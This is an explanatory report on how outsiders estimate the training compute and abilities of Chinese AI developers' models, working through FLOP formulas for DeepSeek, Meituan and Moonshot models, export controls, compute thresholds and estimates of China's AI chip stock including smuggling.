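# Large-scale AI experiments in China and what outsiders can infer from them

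## Who trains large models in China and what outsiders can see

A small group of Chinese companies and a few state-backed institutes train some of the largest AI models in the world. Foreign governments, investors and researchers want to know how much computing power these organisations have and how good their models are. No public register records either, so outsiders estimate both from technical reports, downloadable models, customs records, satellite images, filings for share listings and occasional leaks. Governments act on these estimates, above all the United States, which restricts the sale of AI chips to China.

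### How developers make a large model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. A training run is the computation that sets the parameters. For a large model, it uses thousands of chips for weeks or months.

The first and longest stage is pre-training. The model predicts each next token in trillions of tokens of text and code, and after every batch the training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answers more probable. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, pre-trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A pre-trained model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly, so developers then tune it for tasks in a set of stages called post-training. For V4, DeepSeek's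 engineers first turned the pre-trained model into several specialists, each in a field such as mathematics or coding. Each specialist learned from good worked examples and then by reinforcement learning, in which it practised on problems and a scoring system rewarded the answers that met the goal. Finally, the engineers trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists did. This is a form of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek owned all the models involved, but a laboratory can also distil a competitor's model, and Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing so.

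Post-training used to take little compute. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the whole run at 2.788 million chip-hours, of which post-training took about 5,000, or less than 0.2%. Post-training's share has almost certainly grown since. DeepSeek (2026) credits its newest model partly to larger-scale reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, told the press that it had put "significantly greater computing resources" into post-training its latest model, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Neither company gave an amount, which is a problem for outsiders because pre-training is the part they can best work out from a published report.

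A final run also follows a long series of smaller ones. Engineers test an architecture or a mix of data on small models, keep what works, and repeat the test at a larger size before they commit thousands of chips for two months. DeepSeek priced the V3 run at $5.576 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour, and the figure became famous in early 2025 as the cost of catching up with American AI. The company had written in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and trial runs, which can make up most of the total cost. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes estimates of AI computing power and model ability, studied two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed their shares. Final runs took a minority of that computing at both firms, as they had at OpenAI in 2024.

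Launch announcements usually lead with a model's size, which can mean its total or its active parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, most parameters sit in many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The active parameters are the ones used for a given token. The total determines how much memory the model takes up, and the active count largely determines how much arithmetic each token requires. V3 had 671 billion parameters in total and 37 billion active. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion in total and 49 billion active, so the total grew 2.4-fold while the active count grew by only about a third.

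In newer designs, even the number of parameters used per token is an incomplete measure of computation. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion of its 552 billion parameters on each token it reads and 16 billion on each token it writes. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 passes the data through 28 of its layers twice, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026), so it does more arithmetic per token than its parameter count implies.

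### The developers

The field has been narrowing. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, found far fewer models on show at Shanghai's main AI conference in July than the hundred or so shown a year earlier.

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and became known worldwide in January 2025 for R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its newest large model is V4.1-Flash, released on 10 September 2026 and updated on 17 October. Its largest is V4-Pro, which DeepSeek began phasing out in September, though V4.1-Pro is still to come. V4.1-Flash and V4-Pro are both open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters and run them.

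Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the company's Kimi website. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, in what it calls the 3-trillion class, on 24 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. The company may list its shares in Hong Kong early in 2027, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).

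Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a spin-off of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. GLM-5.4 came out on 23 November 2026 with about 750 billion parameters. Its managers expect to launch GLM-5.5, about four times the size, in December, according to *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) in the business daily Yicai.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November. Alibaba says the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 71 billion are active (Singh, 2026, *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards*). Tencent, which owns WeChat, launched Hy4 the same month. It had published a preview under an open licence in August and said the final weights would follow, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*.

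ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs its Doubao assistant on models from its Seed research team. ByteDance has generally sold access to the largest of these models and kept their weights private. Meituan, a food-delivery company, has published open-weight models under the name LongCat since 2025. Huawei trains the Pangu models and makes the Ascend chips that Beijing hopes will replace Nvidia's.

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute, announced Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021. Its 1.75 trillion parameters were ten times GPT-3's, but the two totals are not directly comparable because Wu Dao 2.0 was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and GPT-3 was not. It was an early case of a headline parameter count that needs this caveat. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, also state-backed, publishes models under the name Intern. The line between private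 and state-backed developers is not sharp. DeepSeek's latest investors include the state-owned carriers China Mobile and China Telecom, along with its competitors Tencent and Meituan, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026).

### Computing power and ability

Arguments about how far China has got often run together two questions: how much computing goes in, and what the resulting model can do.

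Estimators measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. To add up different chips, they convert each to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak arithmetic speed by that of Nvidia's H100. Peak speed overstates the real performance of any chip, because the processor spends much of a training run waiting for data. Utilization is the share of peak speed that goes to useful work, though people also use the word for the share of a fleet's chips that are busy, and the two can differ widely. How fast data arrives depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside an AI chip. HBM is scarce in China.

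Outsiders measure a model's ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring models. A model may have trained on the tasks in a public benchmark, so careful testers also want held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are not public. To put many benchmarks on one scale, Epoch AI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. It reports results with a 90% interval, a range estimated to have a 90% chance of containing the true value. The main government tester is CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These testers all try to measure the capability gap, which is how far the best Chinese models trail the best American ones, in months or in score.

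The amount of computing used to train a model does not determine its ability, because methods improve. V4.1-Flash has about a third of V4-Pro's parameters, both total and active, and DeepSeek reports that it beats V4-Pro on benchmarks. Outsiders cannot tell whether V4.1-Flash also took about a third of the computing to train, because DeepSeek has not said how much reinforcement learning it used. Computing is also only a rough guide to ability when comparing countries. According to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission of the US Congress, the largest American run of 2025 used some thirty times as much computing as the largest Chinese one. Yet a few months later, DeepSeek put its own lag in reasoning at roughly three to six months.

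Outsiders also cannot reliably infer how much computing a laboratory used from the ability of its models. Laboratories learn from one another's papers and from staff who change jobs, and they can distil stronger models, so a follower might reach a given score with far fewer FLOP than the pioneer. Epoch AI doubts that the saving is large. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing on experiments than on final runs, which suggests that they need to experiment even when they borrow ideas, and rich laboratories also borrow from poor ones. Ability also varies by subject. The commentator scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, judged Kimi K3 comparable to the American frontier in coding but behind a seven-month-old American model in hard mathematics.

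How much work a country can get done with its best model depends partly on how many chips it has to run copies of it, which measuring the model's ability doesn't show. In the second week of November 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. On 16 November, DeepSeek capped free users' conversations and daily use because it was short of chips and data centres, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*.

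### The traces

Some traces exist because a company wanted outsiders to see them. Others are by-products of trade, construction or paperwork.

| Trace | Origin | On computing | On ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical reports | For outsiders | Tokens, active parameters, sometimes chip-hours | The developer's own scores |
| Downloadable weights | For outsiders | Total and active parameters, open to checking | Anyone can run tests |
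| Access over the internet | For outsiders | Weak hints from speed, price and rationing | Anyone can test, but the developer can change the model |
| Speeches and launch events | For outsiders | Claims about chips, seldom with amounts | Claims only |
| Share-listing filings | For investors, under legal penalty | Spending on research computing | Little |
| Customs and trade records | By-product | Chips and servers that cross borders | Nothing |
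| Buildings and power supply | By-product | A ceiling on the chips at one site | Nothing |
| Tenders | By-product | Who is buying which hardware | Little; sometimes the intended use |
| Company registers | By-product | Investors, permitted lines of business | Nothing |

Leaks fit neither group, since somebody chose to release them, usually for reasons that stay private.

Companies sometimes publish very exact numbers, but they choose which ones. DeepSeek gave V3's chip-hours to four digits, whereas Moonshot described the extra post-training of K3.1 Pro without giving a number.

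By-products such as customs records are harder to stage because they aren't made to impress foreign analysts, but they are also harder to interpret. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists this mismatch as consistent with smuggled chips, but two countries' trade figures can also disagree for ordinary reasons, such as goods in transit.

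DeepSeek's entries in the company register are a smaller example. In November 2026 its registered capital rose by 21% and 31 new partners joined the vehicle that holds the investors' stake, which showed that a funding round had closed and who was in it. The reported size of the round, about 105 billion yuan, came from market talk. On 24 November the company added the import and export of goods and technology to its permitted business, along with telecom services, including a class that covers machine rooms and bandwidth, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek 关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026). The change is consistent with DeepSeek preparing to run its own data centres, but it doesn't show how many chips they would hold.

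Downloadable weights are probably the most useful trace, because they bear on both questions and anyone can check them. They may be getting rarer among the most advanced models. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that Alibaba is keeping the model closed, three months after making its first promise to publish the weights of a Max model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights two weeks after launch, as it had promised. For GLM-5.4 it has set no date, and subscribers get the model first, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*. Z.ai gives safety work as the reason. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models, but laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues that they felt no government pressure to close theirs and that Alibaba had made its choice for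 business reasons.

### Export controls and the reasons to shade the truth

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required a licence to export to China AI chips above set performance thresholds and the equipment to make them. It has since changed the thresholds several times and added high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia designed the H800, on which DeepSeek trained V3, to stay below the original thresholds, but an October 2023 revision restricted it too. The separate Entity List names firms that US suppliers may not serve without a licence, including Huawei since 2019 and Z.ai since January 2025. Chinese developers still use foreign chips. People Graylin met in Shanghai said that frontier training relies largely on recent Nvidia hardware, reached through partners abroad. A company that uses smuggled chips, or rents chips in a way Washington might ban, has good reason to report little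 computing capacity. A low figure also makes its engineers look clever and supports the case for easing the controls. Other motives favour reporting more. A firm about to list its shares wants investors to see ample capacity, Huawei has chips to sell, and talk of plentiful domestic chips pleases Beijing and suggests to Washington that the controls are futile.

Company statements about training on Chinese chips are hard to interpret. On 19 November 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said the Qwen team was already training its next generation of models on chips from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head, but he didn't say at what scale. According to OhmyNews, Alibaba has also applied for more American chips than any other company.

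## Estimating the size of a training run from a published report

Alibaba gave no scale in its claim about training on T-Head chips, so outsiders have no figures to calculate from. Technical reports usually provide more information. If the developer has published the model's active parameters and the number of pre-training tokens, anyone can estimate the run's FLOP with a one-line calculation.

### Two routes to the same number

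The standard formula is:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP per active parameter needed to train on one token. Predicting the next token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about 4 more FLOP, about 2 to pass the error signal from each layer to the one before it and about 2 to turn the signal into an adjustment for each parameter.

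The formula's largest omission is usually attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. The computation this takes grows with the length of the text, whatever the parameter count. Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM model includes a separate term for it. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 61 layers and 128 attention heads and was pre-trained on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens, that term would add roughly 10–30%, depending on how one counts. The formula also ignores the routing of tokens to experts and the communication between chips, as Cunningham (2026) notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, written for the newsletter Tech Buzz China. Cunningham treats the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. An estimate for GLM-5.4 also has to count the repeated layers twice.

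The second route starts from the hardware:

FLOP = chips × time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization here is the share of peak speed, not the share of a fleet's chips that are busy. Developers also use this method before training. South Korea's SK Telecom had 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days for its model A.X K2. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), its engineers calculated the total FLOP this allowed and then weighed design choices within that budget. At a third of the B200's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the budget would have been about 2.3×10²⁴ FLOP.

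An outsider who has the inputs for both routes can check one against the other.

### DeepSeek-V3, both ways

DeepSeek published all the figures needed for the check. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, so the first method gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP.

The 2.788 million chip-hours come to 1.0×10¹⁰ chip-seconds. Dividing the FLOP by the chip-seconds gives 3.3×10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. The H800 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H100, 9.9×10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so DeepSeek's chips ran at about 33% of peak. The 14.8 trillion tokens cover only pre-training, which took 2.664 million of the hours, and counting only those hours raises the figure to 35%. Another 119,000 hours went to teaching the model to handle longer texts. Both figures are plausible, since Meta's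 engineers reported 38–43% for the largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on H100s, which exchange data faster than H800s do.

V3's engineers did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the H800 can process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. Utilization falls to about 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak. Percentages of peak from two reports are comparable only if both peaks are for the same number format.

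The check also leaves room for a modest understatement of DeepSeek's chip-hours but very little for a huge one. In an estimate of China's total demand for chips, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* raised V3's chip-hours by half to allow for likely underreporting. That increase would lower utilization to about 22%, which is low but possible. If DeepSeek had used ten times the reported hours, utilization would be about 3%, which is hard to believe of engineers this skilled.

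That argument depends on DeepSeek having reported the token count honestly, which only DeepSeek can verify. Anyone can count the active parameters, because the weights are public, but nobody can work out from the weights how many tokens the model was trained on. A developer who understated the tokens and the hours by the same factor would pass the check.

Another detail in the report suggests that the reported chip-hours may be slightly low. DeepSeek wrote that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and multiplying that by the 14.8 trillion training tokens gives exactly the reported total of 2,664,000. The company may therefore have multiplied a measured speed by the number of tokens instead of adding up logged hours. If so, the total leaves out time lost to faults and restarts. The lost time was probably small, since DeepSeek reported no rollbacks.

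### What DeepSeek-V3 and R1 cost

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for V3 is the cost of renting chips for one final training run, assuming $2 per chip-hour. People soon compared it with different kinds of figures. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compares V3's "$5–6M" with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The comparison is fair only if the $100 million is also the rental cost of one final run.

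The figure leaves out salaries and part of the cost of V3's post-training, as well as the research and trial runs that DeepSeek said it had excluded. DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from a model in the R1 series, and the 5,000 GPU-hours it reported for post-training are far too few to include training that model. The figure also prices the hardware at a rental rate, but DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s. At around $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $60 million.

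The best-known outside estimate, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in January 2025, put DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. That figure and the $5.6 million for V3 can both be right. The $5.6 million is the cost of repeating the final run on rented chips with the recipe already known, while the $1.6 billion is an estimate for the whole fleet, which DeepSeek also used for other research and for serving customers. Neither is the cost of developing V3. If the final run took a fifth of the programme's computing, the whole programme would have cost about $28 million at the same rental price.

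A second low figure followed in September 2025, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1. The company put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on 512 H800s. That covers only the step from V3 to R1, because R1 started from V3's pre-trained parameters. Training both models cost about $5.9 million, and even that total leaves out preparatory experiments on smaller models, for which DeepSeek used older Nvidia A100s. At $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 buys 147,000 chip-hours, about thirty times what V3's post-training took and an early sign of how fast post-training would grow.

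Commentators credited R1's low cost to its architecture, its heavy use of reinforcement learning and clever engineering under export controls, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The formula gives an estimate of how much computation the architecture saved. If V3 had used all 671 billion of its parameters for every token, pre-training would have taken 6.0×10²⁵ FLOP, eighteen times as much as it did. Any developer could have achieved most of that saving by training a mixture-of-experts model.

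### LongCat-2.0 and the unnamed chip

Meituan disclosed less about LongCat-2.0, which it says it trained entirely on Chinese chips. The *LongCat-2.0* model card lists 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active, and more than 35 trillion tokens. Pre-training therefore took about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or 1.0×10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as V3. The 48 billion is an average. According to Cunningham, the model uses between 33 and 56 billion parameters depending on the difficulty of the input, so the estimate would be 0.7×10²⁵ FLOP if every token were easy and 1.2×10²⁵ if every token were hard.

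Meituan did not name the chip. Many commentators took it to be Huawei's Ascend 910C, as xyzlabs reported in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*. Cunningham concluded that it was the older Ascend 910B or a comparable Chinese chip, because Meituan had said that its accelerators had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes, and that memory was the main bottleneck. The 910B has 64 gigabytes, while the 910C has 128 and Huawei's newer 950 series has 112 to 144.

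The inference could be wrong. A 910C is a package of two processors, each with its own 64 gigabytes of memory, and software can treat them as separate devices. Meituan also described clusters of up to 48 machines joined by fast links. This matches Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of the 910C packages, eight to a machine. Meituan may therefore have used 910Cs and counted each half as an accelerator. The FLOP estimate would stay the same, and the training time would be roughly the same, since half a 910C is about as fast as a 910B. But the 50,000 accelerators would be 25,000 packages of a newer chip.

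To estimate the training time, Cunningham assumed that the chips ran at 30% of peak, the utilization Huawei had reported for a tuned run of its own Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascend processors. The 910B's 16-bit peak is 320 to 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the version. At 30% of that, 50,000 chips need 19 to 24 days to perform 1.0×10²⁵ FLOP. Large clusters also lose time to failures, restarts and slow communication, so Cunningham assumed that the run made progress for only 40–75% of the elapsed time. The central estimate was about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. Together, these assumptions allow a range of 26 to 61 days.

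Meituan has published a few details that can be checked against this estimate. According to Tabbit's summary of its technical blog, training took more than a month on more than 50,000 chips, which is consistent with 33 days but also with 50. A copy of the model card from 30 June put pre-training at "millions of accelerator-hours", which is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Even at 100% of the faster 910B's peak, the run would need 7 million hours, and at 30% it would need 23 million, not counting interruptions. Cunningham's 1.7 million chip-days equal 41 million chip-hours, so "millions of accelerator-days" would fit much better.

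Meituan's previous large model offers a rougher comparison. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes about 27 billion active parameters, more than 20 trillion tokens and 30 days of training on "tens of thousands" of accelerators. The parameter and token counts imply about 3.2×10²⁴ FLOP. If LongCat-2.0 did take 33 days, Meituan's cluster ran nearly three times as fast as the one it used a year earlier. A move from about 20,000 chips to 50,000 would explain most of the increase, but "tens of thousands" is too vague to confirm it. Claims that engineers raised utilization 1.5-fold during the project don't help either, because nobody has published the starting value.

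### Which stages of DeepSeek V4 ran on Huawei chips

When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of V4's training. Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei said which stage of training used them, and chip requirements differ greatly between stages.

Pre-training needs a great deal of arithmetic and constant communication across the whole cluster. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascend 910Cs or 950DTs in pre-training. Reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating answers for a scoring system to judge. Many separate copies of the model can do this, and the limit is often how fast a chip can read its memory, so here one GB300 does the work of only about three to five Ascends. A developer with both kinds of chip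 would sensibly keep the Nvidia ones for pre-training.

In a leaked talk with investors in July, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company's allocation was about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Cunningham calculated that this many could plausibly serve DeepSeek's users and do much of its post-training, and found no evidence that V4's pre-training ran on Huawei hardware.

The arithmetic does not rule out that DeepSeek pre-trained V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend chips. The model has 49 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP. At the training speeds Cunningham assumes for Ascend chips, 16,000 of them would need about two months. But Liang was speaking three months after the preview came out, and DeepSeek may have had far fewer Huawei chips when it pre-trained the model. DeepSeek most likely pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips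 and used Ascends for some of the post-training, though only DeepSeek could confirm this.

### Kimi K3 and the borrowed token count

Moonshot has released K3's weights and a 47-page technical report, but not the number of tokens used in pre-training. Outsiders estimating the size of the run can therefore calculate one input precisely but have to guess the token count.

An estimate of K3's training run made in launch week would have been too low by about half, because its first input, the number of active parameters, was wrong. When Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026, it disclosed that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and picks 16 of its 896 experts for each token. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reported an estimate of 50 billion active parameters, which is 16/896 of 2.8 trillion. But a mixture-of-experts model also has parts that work on every token, such as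 the attention layers and, in K3, two experts that are always on. Moonshot's report put the active count at 104.2 billion. Rots (2026), in *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation*, rebuilt the design in code and counted 104.1 billion.

For the tokens, Cunningham borrowed LongCat-2.0's 35 trillion and arrived at about 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP. With those inputs the formula actually gives 6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion, or 2.2×10²⁵. Cunningham doesn't explain the difference. A corpus of about 38 trillion tokens would produce the higher figure, but Cunningham also describes K3 as needing slightly more than twice LongCat's computing, which fits 2.2 better than 2.4. A 10% slip hardly matters beside the uncertainty in the tokens:

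| Tokens assumed for K3 | Where the number comes from | Pre-training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion | Moonshot's disclosure for Kimi K2 | 1.0×10²⁵ |
| 30.5 trillion | Kimi K2 plus the continued pre-training for K2.5 | 1.9×10²⁵ |
| 35 trillion | LongCat-2.0 | 2.2×10²⁵ |
| 70 trillion | Double LongCat-2.0 | 4.4×10²⁵ |
| 160 trillion | What it would take to reach 10²⁶ | 1.0×10²⁶ |

The compute estimate is proportional to the number of training tokens, and the 15.5 trillion in the *Kimi K2* (2025) report is probably too low for K3. Moonshot had already gone well past that figure with Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, when it described continuing K2's pre-training on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. Developers also usually train larger models on more data. According to genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot's engineers argue in the K3 report that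 open-weight developers have neglected bigger models and more data in favour of post-training, so Moonshot is unlikely to have kept its own data at the old level. A reasonable estimate for K3 is between 1.5 and 4.5×10²⁵ FLOP, with 2.2×10²⁵ as a middle value.

The estimate so far covers only pre-training. In post-training, Moonshot trained nine specialist models and distilled them into one. It also created 51.2 million sandboxes, small isolated computers where the model practises tasks, for training and evaluation together. Nobody outside the company knows how many tokens the model processed in each. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, and learning from it takes 6 more. If the model processed an average of 100,000 tokens per sandbox and learned from all of them, this would have taken about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of the pre-training estimate. At a million tokens per sandbox,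 it would have taken twice the pre-training estimate. These token counts are only illustrations, but both are possible for a model that can handle a million tokens at once.

Cunningham also used the second method in reverse, to see whether China could train a model like K3 without Nvidia chips. Pre-training would take roughly 49 days on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs (33 to 146 days, depending on utilization and time lost to failures). On 50,000 Nvidia GB300s, it could in theory take about five days.

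### Why the final run is a small part of the total

Cunningham estimates that the final run uses perhaps a fifth or less of a programme's computing, with the rest going to earlier trial runs and later post-training. If the final run was a fifth of K3's programme, the whole programme would have used about 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP. Cunningham therefore estimates that a mostly domestic programme of K3's size would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year, although the final run might occupy 50,000 of them for only seven weeks.

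The fifth is a rule of thumb. The best public evidence for the general claim is Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which draws on the share-listing filings of MiniMax and Z.ai. The study compares each company's spending on research computing with the estimated cost of the models it released a quarter later, to allow for the delay between training and launch. For MiniMax, it compares spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the estimated cost of models released in 2025.

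Much of the uncertainty in that comparison comes from the cost of the final runs. The companies reported their total spending under legal penalty for false statements, but the final-run costs are mostly Epoch AI's FLOP estimates converted into dollars. If Epoch undercounts the training corpus or misses a stage of post-training, the final run looks like a smaller share of spending than it was. These errors would have to be large for final runs to have been most of the spending, so the finding that they were a small minority is probably right even if the exact share is not.

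A published report is weak evidence of a company's total computing capacity. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips to train V3, but it could have owned only those or many times more.

### Compute thresholds

Governments have used FLOP to set regulatory thresholds because developers can estimate it before they train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models that used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but people still use the number as shorthand for a frontier model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

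K3 shows how poorly pre-training compute tracks ability. On the middle estimate, its pre-training used less than 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP, about a twentieth of the 5×10²⁶ that Epoch AI attributes to xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run on its mid-2026 list. Yet in July 2026 scaling01 placed K3 only about five months behind the American frontier.

One cause is the spread of mixture-of-experts designs. If K3 had used all its parameters for every token, training it on the same corpus would have taken 5.9×10²⁶ FLOP, well over the threshold. Another is that training methods keep improving. Moonshot claims that K3's design and training methods together make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. If so, one FLOP used to train K3 produced about as much ability as 2.5 used to train K2. Computing after pre-training also matters. DeepSeek updated V4-Flash on 31 July without changing its architecture or size, and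 reported that extra post-training had made it outperform the V4-Pro preview on several coding and agent benchmarks. The formula gives the same estimate for V4-Flash before and after the update.

A fixed computing threshold for frontier models also goes out of date, since Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI defines frontier models as the ten with the most training computing at the time of release, so its threshold rises with the field. But this definition still ranks models by computing, and laboratories with little of it have stayed close to the leaders. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, a far larger gap than the one between their models.

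Thresholds still help identify the largest runs, and they take much less work to apply than tests of ability. They work badly for models near a threshold, especially when outsiders estimate the compute. The formula gives 0.97×10²⁵ FLOP for V4-Pro and 1.01×10²⁵ for LongCat-2.0, just under and just over the European threshold. Counting the compute for attention and post-training would probably put both above it.

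## Counting China's AI chips

A training run uses only some of a company's chips, so analysts estimate the national total by adding up the chips from each source. Chinese companies can buy foreign chips legally, buy smuggled or Chinese-made ones, or rent time on chips abroad. Outsiders know the legal purchases fairly well and can roughly estimate Chinese production, but they have to guess at much of the smuggling and renting.

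### The April 2026 estimate

In April 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published an estimate that covers all four sources. Its analyst, Aqib Zakaria, converted every chip to H100-equivalents by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, as Epoch AI does, and got a total of about 2.8 million.

| Source | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
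| Bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sellers' financial reports |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Criminal cases, journalism, simulation |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Analysts' estimates, some company reports |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Known clusters, tenders, an allowance for unknown ones |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

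ChinaTalk is confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude. Its separate estimate, based on demand for computing, was nearly the same.

The interval for the total is wider than the four parts justify. Its ends match the sums of the parts' lower and upper ends, so the total would reach 4.8 million only if every part were near its maximum at once. That is far less likely than the 5% chance implied by the top of a 90% interval. If the errors in the four parts were independent, the interval would be roughly 2.2 to 4 million. This corrects only the arithmetic, and a badly chosen input could still put the true figure outside either range. ChinaTalk also made no deduction for chips that have burnt out.

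### Legal purchases

Nvidia and AMD are listed companies that report their revenue, and for much of the period they sold chips to China that few others bought. Each time the US tightened its export thresholds, Nvidia designed a weaker model for the Chinese market, and nearly all of those chips went there.

| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
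| Nvidia A800 | To October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | To October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | To April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | To October 2022 and April 2025 | 36,000 | 22,000 |

The A100 count is the least certain, because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide and analysts have to guess China's share. The AMD row probably contains an error. ChinaTalk counts each MI308X as two-thirds of an H100, but the US thresholds at the time required a licence for any chip above about 0.3 of an H100. Correcting this would remove at least 12,000 H100-equivalents, which hardly affects the total.

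ChinaTalk left out orders for Nvidia's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100, because nobody had confirmed any deliveries. The US government now considers H200 sales case by case and charges a 25% tariff. The Chinese government discourages the purchases but made exceptions for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Each H200 counts as one H100, so a few large deliveries could make the April figure for legal purchases obsolete.

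### How to estimate smuggling

Analysts estimate smuggling with Monte Carlo simulations. They write the total as a formula, then choose a range for each uncertain input and decide how likely the values within it are. A computer picks a random value for every input, calculates the total and repeats this many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's case). The median is the middle result. The 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and highest 5% of results.

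The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the first well-known estimate of this kind in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). CNAS multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sold in a year. The inputs came from journalists. In 2024 the New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell banned chips, and the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors. CNAS used a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

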